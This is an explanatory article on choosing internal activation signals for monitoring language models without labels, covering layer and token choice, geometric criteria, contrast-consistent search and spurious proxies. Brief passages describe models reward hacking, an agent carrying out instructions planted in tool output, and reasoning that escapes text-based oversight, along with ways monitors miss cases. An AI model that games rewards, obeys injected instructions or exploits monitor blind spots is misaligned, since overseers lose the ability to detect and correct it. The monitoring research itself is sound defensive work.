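# Choosing which internal signals of a language model to monitor without labels, and the risk of spurious proxies

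## What it means to choose an internal signal without labels

Activation monitoring means watching a language model's internal computation, alongside or instead of its text, for signs of something the operator wants to know about, such as a false answer, a request for help with a cyberattack, or a change in the model's behavior. A model computes millions of internal numbers for a single page of text, and none comes with a description, so someone has to decide which to watch. Developers usually collect examples, mark each one as good or bad, and keep the signals that best separate the two groups. Label-free selection means making the same decision without marking the examples, using only the internal numbers.

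Demand for such monitors is rising because a model's text is becoming a less complete record of what it does. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a concern at Anthropic that more of a model's reasoning may now happen without appearing in its written output. Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the company's recent models, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

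### Activations, probes and scores

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes an activation for each token, which is a vector, or ordered list of numbers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta used in many experiments in this field, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of 100 tokens yields 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers. An activation can reflect earlier tokens but not later ones, which is why many monitors read the activation at the last token of an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes these vectors as rich in information about the computation but opaque to a human reader.

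A signal is any number computed from activations that a monitor could watch. The most common kind comes from a linear probe, a very small classifier with the formula

$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

where *x* is the activation, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score *s* measures how far along that direction an activation lies. Many probes then squeeze *s* into the range from 0 to 1 so that it can serve as a probability. A text has many tokens and therefore many scores, which the monitor must combine by taking their average, their maximum or the value at one chosen token.

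The monitor compares the result with a threshold. If the score is higher, the monitor can block the request, pass it to a larger and more expensive model, or call in a person. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's system runs activation classifiers on every token a model produces and escalates anomalies to automated investigators. Checking every token takes little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations, and the probe adds little more than one multiplication per activation value.

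The usual measure of a signal's quality is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name comes from a graph, but the number has a simpler meaning: the chance that a random positive case, one with the property the monitor should detect, scores above a random negative one. Ties count half. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

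Suppose a model gives five answers, two wrong and three right, and a signal should be higher on the wrong ones. The wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and the right ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one wrong and one right answer in which the wrong answer scores higher. Here that is five of the six pairs, or 0.83, since the only exception is the pair with scores 0.4 and 0.7. A signal unrelated to the errors would have an AUROC near 0.5, and a perfect one would have an AUROC of 1. Multiplying every score by minus one lowers the AUROC to 0.17, although the signal holds exactly as much information as before. The scores alone don't show whether high values indicate wrong answers or right ones.

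AUROC also doesn't take the alarm threshold into account, so a monitor can rank cases well and still miss them at the threshold in use. Gao tested whether a monitor could predict when an agent would carry out instructions planted in a tool's output. The agent was built on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold Gao had fixed in advance to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions. Gao had wanted at least 40 such cases and considers the sample too small, though catching none of 38 makes a true detection rate above about 8% unlikely.

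### How developers build probes today

Google DeepMind's misuse probes for Gemini are a full-scale example of choosing a signal with labels. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Security experts curated and labelled short attack prompts, along with harmless look-alikes such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. The team added synthetic conversations and ordinary traffic stripped of personal information. They read activations at a fixed layer in the middle of the model, trained each probe to reproduce the labels from 100 random starting points, and kept the version with the lowest error on a separate labelled validation set. They used the same set to choose the threshold, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily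 as a missed attack. The best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the work informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini.

Even when trained with labels, these probes could still fail on inputs unlike their training data. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens, trained only on short prompts, missed 99% of the attacks in very long ones. A more elaborate probe that took the highest average over short windows of text, also trained only on short prompts, missed 3%.

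Anthropic has gone further in replacing human labellers with synthetic data. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, 2025) trained linear probes on about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to obtain information about bioweapons. Claude models wrote all the prompts to a specification, so each prompt came with its label. The probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model, with almost no extra computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a production-grade successor that runs a linear probe on all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a second stage that uses more computation. The whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic.

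Synthetic labels can be even simpler. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire looked for a signal of reward hacking, in which a model meets the criterion for success without doing the task. The company averaged the activations for each of two kinds of simple, made-up code examples and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction that can be used as a probe. But all of these projects began with someone who could describe the failure in advance.

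### Why labels may be missing

Sometimes nobody can label a model's answers as true or false, because even experts don't know the right answer. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) is concerned with tasks like this, which are beyond human ability. On an open research question, for example, a model may give a confident reply, and the operator has nothing to compare it with.

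In other cases, people would recognise the failure at once, but it has rarely or never happened. Most code that a model writes is harmless, so a collection of its output may contain no malicious examples. Canavan and colleagues reproduce this situation by training detectors on sets of command-line scripts in which 50%, 99% or 100% are safe. When all the scripts are safe, any method that learns by comparing good cases with bad ones has no bad cases to use. Developers can fill the gap with synthetic failures, as Anthropic did for bioweapons prompts, but these will not match misbehaviour that the developers did not foresee.

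Even when labels exist, they can be wrong. Language models pick up human misconceptions from the human writing they learn from. If annotators share a misconception with the model, they mark its false answer as true, and a probe trained on their labels learns what annotators believe. Collecting more labels from the same people makes the probe fit their beliefs more closely.

And sheer volume can rule out marking by hand. Goodfire notes that one recent Anthropic investigation covered 481 million transcripts.

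### The choices, and what stands in for labels

Building a monitor takes at least six decisions. With labels, each can be made by choosing the option that best separates positive cases from negative ones. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, trains a simple probe at each of 32 layers and picks the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on held-out portions of the training data. Without labels, developers can't compare options this way and need a separate criterion for each decision.

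| Choice | With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | The layer whose probe has the highest AUROC | Convention (often the middle), or the geometry of the activations, such as how many dimensions they fill |
| Token position | The position where probes do best | A rule, such as the last token or the end of the first sentence |
| Direction or feature | Weights that reproduce the labels, or the difference between two class averages | Consistency between opposite answers, largest variance, or a written description of a component |
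| Score | Whatever predicts the label best | Position along the direction, dispersion among repeated answers, or distance from trusted data |
| Sign | The way round that puts AUROC above 0.5 | An assumption, such as "unusual means bad" |
| Threshold | Lowest weighted error on a validation set | A percentile of the scores on ordinary traffic |

Each entry in the right-hand column is a fact about activations, a convention or a guess, and none refers to the property the monitor should detect. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) relies on consistency, looking for a direction along which two contradictory answers get confident and opposite scores. Anomaly detection relies on distance from trusted data. In each case the designer bets that the chosen property coincides with the property of interest.

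Even the threshold, which seems the easiest item to settle without labels, requires enough traffic that someone has confirmed is ordinary. An operator can then set the threshold so that 5% of this traffic raises an alarm. Gao calculates that at least 59 independent normal cases are needed to say with 95% confidence that a threshold keeps false alarms at or below 5%. One benchmark had only 23 available, so Gao's procedure did not set a threshold.

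The substitutes reduce accuracy by an amount that depends on the task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose single neurons, the smallest working units of a model, to detect harmful text without labelled examples or training. An AI agent or a similarity search picked the neurons by the passages that activate them, automated descriptions of them, and their effect on the model's output. The neurons generally did better than keyword search and usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

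### Three grades of "label-free"

Researchers use "unsupervised" and "label-free" loosely, and anyone who wants to reuse a result needs to know which steps the words cover.

In the strict sense, choosing a signal without labels means using no labels at any step. The operator chooses the layer, position, direction, score, sign and threshold from unlabeled data and never learns the error rate. Anyone who monitors answers that nobody can check is in this position.

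Published work more often makes the choices without labels, then uses labels to evaluate the results. This is sound as long as the evaluation doesn't change the method. Canavan and colleagues score their detectors against the true answers on a held-out test set, and note that such answers would not be available for real tasks beyond human ability.

The third grade is harder to spot because labels are used to settle details of the method. In the same experiments, the probes read the layer at which CCS performed best on a set of school mathematics problems, a comparison that depends on knowing the answers. For the unsupervised probes, the sign was the one that gave the higher AUROC. The paper states both choices, and the rule for the sign follows earlier practice, but an operator without labels could not make either choice this way. Labels are also used when a researcher tries several prompt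 wordings or hyperparameter settings and keeps the best.

Choosing a layer and sign by their scores on the test answers can make a method look better than it is. Suppose a signal is pure noise, and the test has 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones. Its AUROC will land within about 0.04 of 0.5 roughly two times in three. If the experimenter instead keeps the best of 32 layers and the better of the two signs, judged on those same 200 answers, the expected AUROC is about 0.6, assuming the layers behave independently. Neighbouring layers resemble one another, so the real inflation is somewhat smaller, but the noise would still look like a weak detector.

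A procedure may also use no labels at one step and depend on them at the next. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) choose a layer by the geometry of its activations and a token position by a punctuation rule, both without labels. They then train a small neural network on labelled answers to detect hallucinations. Their method would therefore help someone who has labels and wants to avoid a search over layers, but it would not give a working monitor to someone without labels.

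### Targets, confounds and spurious proxies

A monitor's target is the property it should detect. A confound is another property that varies with the signal. A spurious proxy is a signal that follows a confound, so it predicts the target only while the confound and the target are correlated.

Answer length is a simple example of a spurious proxy. Suppose a service gives 100 short answers a day, 10 of them wrong, and 100 long ones, 40 of them wrong, because hard questions tend to draw long replies. Its operator finds a direction in the activations that separates the answers neatly into two groups, but the direction measures only length. An alarm on the high-scoring group, the long answers, catches 40 of the 50 errors. The AUROC is 0.70, which many people would accept for a modest error detector.

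Then users start asking for detailed answers. The questions and the 50 mistakes stay the same, but all 200 answers are now long. Every answer gets the same score, so the AUROC falls to 0.5 and the alarm goes off 200 times a day, 150 of them for correct answers. An operator with fresh labels would find the fault quickly, but without them the operator sees only that the alarms have doubled, which would also happen if the model started making more mistakes.

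Selecting a signal without labels is more likely to pick up a spurious proxy, such as answer length, than selecting one with labels. Labelled data can include long correct answers and short wrong ones, and training on them makes the probe rely less on length. A rule that looks for large variation in the activations has no such correction, so it can select length, which varies a lot between answers.

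Goodfire raised the same doubt about its reward-hacking direction and checked it against ordinary web text. One of the highest-scoring passages was about manufacturers who build computers to run fast only during speed tests. This passage is very different from the code examples that produced the direction, so a quirk of the code is unlikely to explain its score. However, the passage only describes gaming a test, and a monitor that gives high scores to both describing it and doing it could flag an agent that is only discussing the rules.

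## Choosing the layer and the token position

Building a monitor starts with choosing which layer to read and at which token, and these choices can matter as much as the design of the probe. Wang and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to detect hallucinations, meaning fluent answers that are false or that the source text does not support. The average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.73 depending only on the rule for choosing the layer. The best figure then rose to 0.88 when they read the signal at the end of the answer's first sentence instead of at the end of the whole answer.

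### The best layer is usually near the middle

With labels, a developer can find the best layer by trying them all. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) did this for three models and three datasets. Depending on the dataset, the best layer was the 12th, 13th or 14th of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and the 14th or 16th of 32 in Mistral 7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was the 18th of 28 on all three datasets.

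Skipping this search and using the middle layer would have lowered the average AUROC only slightly, from 0.952 at the best layer to 0.941. The last layer averaged 0.918. However, Lee and colleagues gave the models ready-made correct and incorrect answers to read, which is a different task from judging what a model writes itself. In a small pilot, a direction learned from ready-made answers had an AUROC of 0.477 on generated ones, which is about chance. The small difference between the best and middle layers may not carry over to generated answers either.

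Layers that work well also tend to be next to one another. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports a broad plateau in probe performance across the upper-middle layers of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with a peak at layer 23 in both. Each model was measured only once, so the plateau is better established than the exact peak.

The usual explanation is that early layers still mostly represent the words of the input and the last layers prepare the next token, so the meaning of the text is clearest in the middle layers. If so, the best layer should depend on the target. In *Probe, Don't Prompt* (2026), a probe had to identify which source a question named, and the first layers did better than the middle ones because the name appeared in the question itself. Choosing a middle layer is a sensible default that needs no labels, but it gives no indication of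 when the target is an exception.

### Three ways to rank layers by their geometry

Wang and colleagues tested criteria that score each layer using only its activations. For question answering, they used activations from 10,000 answers per dataset. The developer picks the layer with the highest or lowest score.

RankMe estimates how many directions the activations fill. Stack the activations of all the answers into a table with one row per answer. A standard decomposition of this table gives its singular values, written σ, which measure how far the activations extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. RankMe converts them to shares and takes the exponential of their entropy:

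$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

Two directions with equal shares give a RankMe of 2. If the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, RankMe falls to about 1.4 because the second direction contributes little. The developer picks the layer with the highest RankMe, on the theory that a linear probe can more easily separate points that spread over many directions.

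Curvature treats the activations of successive tokens as a path and measures how sharply the path turns. If $h_t$ is the activation at token *t* and $v_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$ is the step that leads to it, the turning angle is

$$\kappa_t = \arccos\left(\frac{v_{t-1} \cdot v_t}{\|v_{t-1}\|\,\|v_t\|}\right)$$

The criterion averages this angle over each text and then over all texts. A straight path has a curvature of zero. Earlier research found that training straightens these paths, especially in the middle layers, and that straighter paths correlate with better performance on other tasks. The developer therefore picks the layer with the lowest curvature here.

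Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent coordinates needed to locate a point within the data. A spiral staircase's handrail occupies three-dimensional space, and RankMe could give it a value near 3, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because the distance along the rail locates any point on it.

Wang and colleagues estimate this number from each activation's two nearest neighbours. Let $r_1$ be the distance to the nearest and $r_2$ the distance to the second nearest, and let $\mu = r_2/r_1$. If the points are about evenly spread at that small scale, the share of activations with a ratio below μ is

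$$F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-d}$$

where *d* is the intrinsic dimension. Half of the ratios then lie below $2^{1/d}$, which is 2 in one dimension and only 1.07 in ten. Ratios crowded near 1 therefore indicate a high dimension. Rearranging the formula gives $-\log(1-F) = d \log \mu$, so the estimator plots one side against the other and reads *d* from the slope of the line.

Noise also distorts estimates of intrinsic dimension most when they rely on nearest neighbours. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, used a version of the estimator that includes more distant neighbours, and looked for a range of distances over which the estimate stayed stable. They found intrinsic dimensions in the tens for models whose activations have 4,096 numbers.

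### The first effective peak

The obvious rule is to choose the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension. Wang and colleagues found that the dimension often peaks twice, once in the middle layers and again near the output. The later peak is often the higher one, and probes there do worse. Their own criterion, the first effective peak of intrinsic dimension (FEPoID), takes the earlier peak but tries to avoid small bumps on the way up to it:

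1. Estimate the intrinsic dimension at every layer.
2. List the local peaks, which are layers with a higher value than the layers on either side.
3. Starting with the earliest peak, look ahead *w* layers, or as far as the last layer. Discard the peak if the values after it rise at every step to the end of this window and finish above the peak.
4. Choose the first peak that survives. If none does, choose the earliest.

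Here is an invented model with ten layers, and a window of *w* = 3:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 6 | 9 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 13 | 12 | 16 | 19 |

The earliest peak is at layer 2, where the dimension is 9. The next three values are 8, 11 and 14, which rise at every step and finish above 9, so the rule excludes layer 2. The next peak is at layer 6, where the dimension is 17. The three values after it are 13, 12 and 16, which neither rise at every step nor finish above 17, so the rule selects layer 6. Choosing the layer with the highest dimension would have given layer 10.

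A single estimate can change which layer the rule chooses. If layer 4 had come out at 7 instead of 11, the rise after layer 2 would no longer be steady, and the rule would choose layer 2, even though the curve later rises to more than twice its height there. The rule also requires choosing a window size. Wang and colleagues used 7 for most models and 3 for the smallest. They found that performance changed little over a wide range of values, except on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where larger windows did visibly better when the probes read the end of the first sentence.

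### How well the criteria choose

The experiments covered five question-answering datasets, two summarisation datasets and models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For question answering, each model wrote one answer per question. Answers that matched the reference exactly counted as correct, and another language model judged the rest. Wang and colleagues then trained the same small neural network at each layer, using 9,000 labelled answers for training and 1,000 for validation, and tested it on 7,405 to 10,000 more.

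The table gives average AUROCs for the two main models, with probes applied to the last token. The bottom row shows results for a rule that does use labels. It picks the layer whose probe has the lowest loss on the validation answers.

| Rule for choosing the layer | Llama 3.1 8B, questions | Mistral 7B, questions | Llama 3.1 8B, summaries | Mistral 7B, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest RankMe | 0.686 | 0.739 | 0.592 | 0.701 |
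| Lowest curvature | 0.697 | 0.847 | 0.571 | 0.741 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.734 |
| FEPoID | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.608 | 0.771 |
| Lowest validation loss (uses labels) | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.591 | 0.712 |

FEPoID works better than choosing the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it raised Llama's AUROC from 0.69 to 0.78, because the layer with the highest dimension was very late in the model.

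FEPoID and validation loss differed little on question answering. They tied overall on Llama, although FEPoID was ahead by 0.02 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set, and behind by 0.03 on TriviaQA. On Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, validation loss was slightly better on average, at 0.711 against 0.706. FEPoID's clearest lead was on Mistral's summaries. It was also ahead on Llama's summaries, but with an AUROC of only 0.61 the detector was still poor.

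FEPoID chooses the layer without labels, but training the probe still requires them, so anyone who can train the probe can also choose the layer by validation loss. Trying all 32 layers that way took about 30 seconds, compared with 10 for FEPoID. The rule would be far more useful to someone with no labels, who might use it to choose the layer for a detector such as EigenScore, which measures how much repeated answers differ. Wang and colleagues used FEPoID only for trained probes and ran EigenScore at the middle layer.

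There are two other reasons for caution. First, Wang and colleagues devised FEPoID after examining how intrinsic dimension behaves on these question-answering datasets, so the summaries are a fairer test of it. Second, their tables don't include a probe trained at a fixed middle layer, a choice that takes no extra computation and lost only about 0.01 in the experiments by Lee and colleagues. It is therefore hard to say how much using intrinsic dimension improves on the simplest default.

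### Scoring layers with labels

Other work from 2026, such as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, mostly uses labels to choose layers. Lee and colleagues' method, *LayerMix*, evaluates a probe at every layer using five-fold cross-validation on the training data. It keeps the five layers with the highest average AUROC and averages their probes' predictions. This gave an AUROC of 0.954, slightly above the best single layer, and took about 35 seconds of extra computation.

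A criterion can choose layers poorly even when it uses labels. Lee and colleagues also ranked layers by the distance between the average correct and incorrect activations, relative to the spread within each group. This picked scattered layers and reached only 0.943, barely better than the middle layer, even though the statistic seems close to what a probe needs. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the criterion that gave an AUROC of 0.60 also used labels, to measure how consistent the probe's training gradients are.

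Randomly chosen layers are a useful control. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), a study of detecting hallucinations in parts of an answer, first chose its "critical layers" with a published heuristic based on angles between average activations. After peer review, it also tested one fixed set of random layers on the small model SmolLM2, and their precision and recall matched or exceeded those of the heuristic's layers. This result removes the evidence that the heuristic was helping, though a single random draw doesn't show that random layers are better.

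### Does meaning come first and wording later?

Wang and colleagues explain FEPoID by proposing that the first of the two peaks reflects abstract meaning, which helps a probe detect errors, and that the later one reflects wording that returns as the model prepares to produce the next token.

Cheng and colleagues provide good support for the first half of this account. They measured intrinsic dimension in five models of about 7 billion parameters and trained small classifiers at each layer to recover different properties of a sentence. As the dimension rose to its main peak, the classifiers became worse at recovering the sentence's length and the words in it. Classifiers trained to detect scrambled word order or incoherent content were at or near their best accuracy within the peak. For shuffled text, the intrinsic dimension stayed low throughout, so the peak seems to depend on processing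 meaningful language.

The evidence for the second half is weaker. Cheng and colleagues found that individual words became easier to recover again after the main peak, but the classifiers for grammar and meaning mostly kept their accuracy, so information about words did not replace information about meaning. The second peak was also smaller than the first in four of the five models, and they didn't analyse it further. In the fifth, OLMo, some of the classifiers for grammar and meaning did best at the late peak, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this peak reflects surface wording.

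Wang and colleagues compared the layer selected by FEPoID with the three layers on each side of it. On a test of whether a sentence makes sense, the selected layer scored 0.825 and its neighbours scored 0.817 to 0.823. On sorting news articles by topic, all seven layers scored about 0.98. These results show that meaning is easy to read around the selected layer, but the comparison did not extend to the late peak.

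*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) instead recommends the low point after the first peak in the same kind of curve, which would be layer 8 rather than layer 6 in the invented example. Most of its evidence comes from models of proteins and images. In the largest image model, for instance, activations were most likely to have neighbours of the same class where the dimension dipped. In Llama 2 70B, grouping by sentiment was also best at the first low point. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the two studies may disagree partly because Valeriani and colleagues averaged activations over all tokens and judged them by their neighbours, whereas Cheng and colleagues read the last token and trained classifiers.

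A third result fits neither rule well. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that performance on tasks such as classification and retrieval dipped at 40–60% of the model's depth, and that the best layers usually came later. The input tokens were also hardest to identify at the dip, so these layers lost information about wording without capturing meaning any better. Why FEPoID works is still unsettled, so the practical case for it rests on its detection scores.

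### Why the last token can be a bad place to read

Reading the last token, as many monitors do, worked much better for Mistral than for Llama in the question-answering experiments, mainly because Llama often kept writing after it had answered. Wang and colleagues capped answers at 30 tokens. Mistral usually stopped after a sentence, but Llama often reached the cap. When asked which corner of Missouri a radio station was in, Llama named the Ozark Mountains, repeated this in a full sentence, and then began the same sentence again before the cap cut it off. Other Llama answers added side facts or contradicted themselves.

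When a model repeats itself or changes the subject after answering, the activation at the last token partly reflects that later text, which makes the original answer harder to read from it. Wang and colleagues call this end-of-sequence noise. Earlier research they cite got its best results at the token where the correct answer appears, but finding that token requires knowing the correct answer.

Their substitute, first-sentence truncation, needs no labels. A simple program finds the first full stop that isn't part of a decimal, an abbreviation, an initial or an ellipsis, and the probe reads the activation at the end of that sentence. With FEPoID choosing the layer, truncation raised the average AUROC from 0.725 to 0.875 on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and from 0.853 to 0.869 on Mistral, whose answers had less excess text to remove. The average also rose by about 0.08 on both smaller Llama models.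 On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the gain from truncation is several times larger than FEPoID's advantage over choosing the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension. With truncation, FEPoID and validation loss tied again on that model, at 0.875.

Removing the extra text also improved detectors that don't read activations. Predictive entropy measures a model's uncertainty from the probabilities of its sampled answers, and its AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.76 on Llama. On one dataset, PsiLoQA, it rose from 0.36 to 0.79. An AUROC of 0.36 means that correct answers tended to have higher uncertainty than incorrect ones, so an operator who flagged uncertain answers as wrong would have tended to flag correct ones.

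At the selected layers, intrinsic dimension hardly changed with truncation, even though correct and incorrect answers became much easier to separate. A developer therefore can't use intrinsic dimension to choose the token, and a high value is no evidence that the activations distinguish true answers from false ones.

First-sentence truncation also depends on how the model was prompted. Wang and colleagues told the models to answer as briefly as possible, so the answer usually came in the first sentence. If a model reasons before answering, its first sentence may end before it gives the answer, and in a long reply the probe would miss any false claim after that sentence. The evidence on averaging over all tokens instead is mixed. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which averaging did worse than the last token, while Rizwan and colleagues found that it was generally better at matching a sentence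 with its paraphrase rather than with a similarly worded sentence that had a different meaning. Before choosing a token, a developer can read the model's answers to see whether they stop cleanly or run on, without knowing which ones are true.

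## Finding a direction from contrast pairs or from variance

After choosing a layer and a token, a developer has one activation per text and must choose a direction along which to measure it. If the texts are labeled, the difference between the average activations of the two classes is often enough. Otherwise, the developer can build pairs of texts of which exactly one must be true, or look for the directions along which the activations for a mixed set of answers vary most. A more recent alternative is to describe the target to the model in words.

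### Contrast-consistent search, step by step

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced CCS, which uses contrast pairs to answer yes-no questions from a model's activations alone. It relies on the fact that if "yes" is the right answer to a clear-cut question, "no" is wrong.

1. Write out each question twice, once with each answer. "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair.
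2. Run the model on both texts and record the activation at the last token of each.
3. Normalise the two halves separately. Subtract the average "yes" activation from every "yes" activation, and the average "no" activation from every "no" activation.
4. Fit a linear probe that turns each normalised activation into a probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe until the two probabilities in each pair are confident and add up to about one.
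5. To answer a question, take the probability for the "yes" text and one minus the probability for the "no" text, and average them. Above 0.5, the answer is yes.

Nobody has to know the right answers to carry out these steps, and the language model itself stays unchanged.

The fourth step works by minimising a loss, a number that measures how far the probe is from the desired behaviour. If $p^+$ is the probability for the "yes" text and $p^-$ the probability for the "no" text, the loss for one pair is

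$$L = \underbrace{\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min(p^+, p^-)^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

Suppose the probe gives the "yes" text a probability of 0.9 and the "no" text 0.2. The first number would have to be 0.8 to be consistent with the second, so the consistency term is 0.1² = 0.01. The smaller of the two probabilities is 0.2, so the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.05. The probe's answer is the average of 0.9 and 0.8, which is 0.85, a fairly confident yes.

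Both terms are needed because a useless probe can minimize either one alone. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text has a consistency term of 0 but a confidence term of 0.25 for every pair. If the probe instead outputs 0 for every text, the confidence term is 0 but the consistency term is 1.

### What normalisation removes

Before normalisation, the most obvious difference between the two halves is the last word. A probe that only recognised "yes" could give every "yes" text a probability of 1 and every "no" text 0. Its loss would be zero, but it would answer yes to every question. Normalisation subtracts the averages, which removes whatever all the "yes" texts have in common. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes this as removing the most salient feature of the pair differences, and points out that CCS then assumes the next most salient one is knowledge.

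The subtraction also removes part of the target when most questions have the same answer. Suppose that true texts have the value +1 along some direction and false texts have −1. If five of ten questions have the answer yes, the texts that answer yes and the texts that answer no both average 0, and every pair keeps its gap of 2. If nine of the ten have the answer yes, the averages are 0.8 and −0.8, and subtracting them leaves those nine pairs at 0.2 and −0.2, a gap so small that noise can easily reverse it. If all ten have the answer yes, the subtraction removes the gap entirely.

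*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports the same problem in real data. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, accuracy and AUROC dropped considerably once the label split reached 20/80. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, this happened at 10/90. Burns and colleagues had balanced all their datasets, which requires labels. An operator checking a thousand plans for danger hopes that almost all of them are safe, and CCS is least reliable on such imbalanced data. When a question offers two candidate answers, shuffling their order gives a rough balance without labels, but this doesn't help with a yes-no question about a rare event.

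### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models published between 2019 and 2021 and on ten datasets, including ones on sentiment, news topics, story endings and common sense. They turned every dataset into questions with two possible answers. Most datasets contributed 1,000 examples, with 60% used to fit the probe and 40% to test it. Each dataset had about nine prompt wordings. They fitted every probe ten times from random starting points and kept the fit with the lowest loss, a choice that requires no labels.

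They compared CCS with zero-shot prompting, where the model is asked the question and the answer to which it assigns the higher probability is taken. They also used a stronger version, calibrated prompting, which shifts the cut-off so that each answer is chosen half the time. As an upper bound, they trained a probe on the same activations with the true labels. The table gives average accuracy in per cent and includes two simpler methods described below. It excludes the model T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

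| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated prompting | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Top principal component | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 70.1 |
| Bimodal search | 63.6 | 77.9 | 61.9 | 67.4 | 80.0 | 70.2 |
| Probe trained with labels | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

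CCS beat calibrated prompting by 4 points on average, but most of that gain came from T5, and CCS did worse on RoBERTa. CCS was also less sensitive to prompt wording, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points across wordings compared with 6.1. But it scored 12.5 points below the probe trained with labels, so the activations held a good deal of usable information that CCS did not find.

Burns and colleagues also argued that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy the consistency property, so a probe that satisfies it can recover knowledge stored in a model even when the model outputs false text. In support, they showed that probes transfer between tasks. A probe fitted only to Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets. They also put a series of absurd answers before each question, including a human life expectancy of 10 years. This lowered the accuracy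 of prompting on UnifiedQA from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

The unfamiliar format, rather than the false answers, may have caused that last drop. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect. They did not test a model that was lying. A year later, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) disputed the main claim with theorems and with experiments in which they planted distractions in the prompts.

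### Simpler methods do almost as well

The top principal component of a set of vectors is the direction along which they vary most. Burns and colleagues subtracted the normalised "no" activation from the normalised "yes" activation in each pair, found the top principal component of these differences, and sorted the questions by whether their differences fell above or below zero along it. The two texts in a pair are nearly identical except that one is true, so the difference should point one way when the answer is yes and the opposite way when it is no. This standard calculation came within about 1 point of CCS.

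A drawback of using variance as a criterion is that it depends on scale. Stretching a direction at one layer and shrinking it back at the next raises the variance along it at the first layer without changing what the model does. The bimodal search in the table looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clumps. For each candidate direction, it adds the variances on either side of zero, divides by the total variance, and looks for the lowest ratio. Stretching a direction doesn't change this ratio, so the search avoids the scale problem.

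Farquhar and colleagues applied k-means, a common clustering method, to the same differences. It starts with two arbitrary centres, assigns each difference to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. They found that k-means and the top principal component gave similar results. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, both were generally as accurate as CCS or better, and their results varied less between random starting points.

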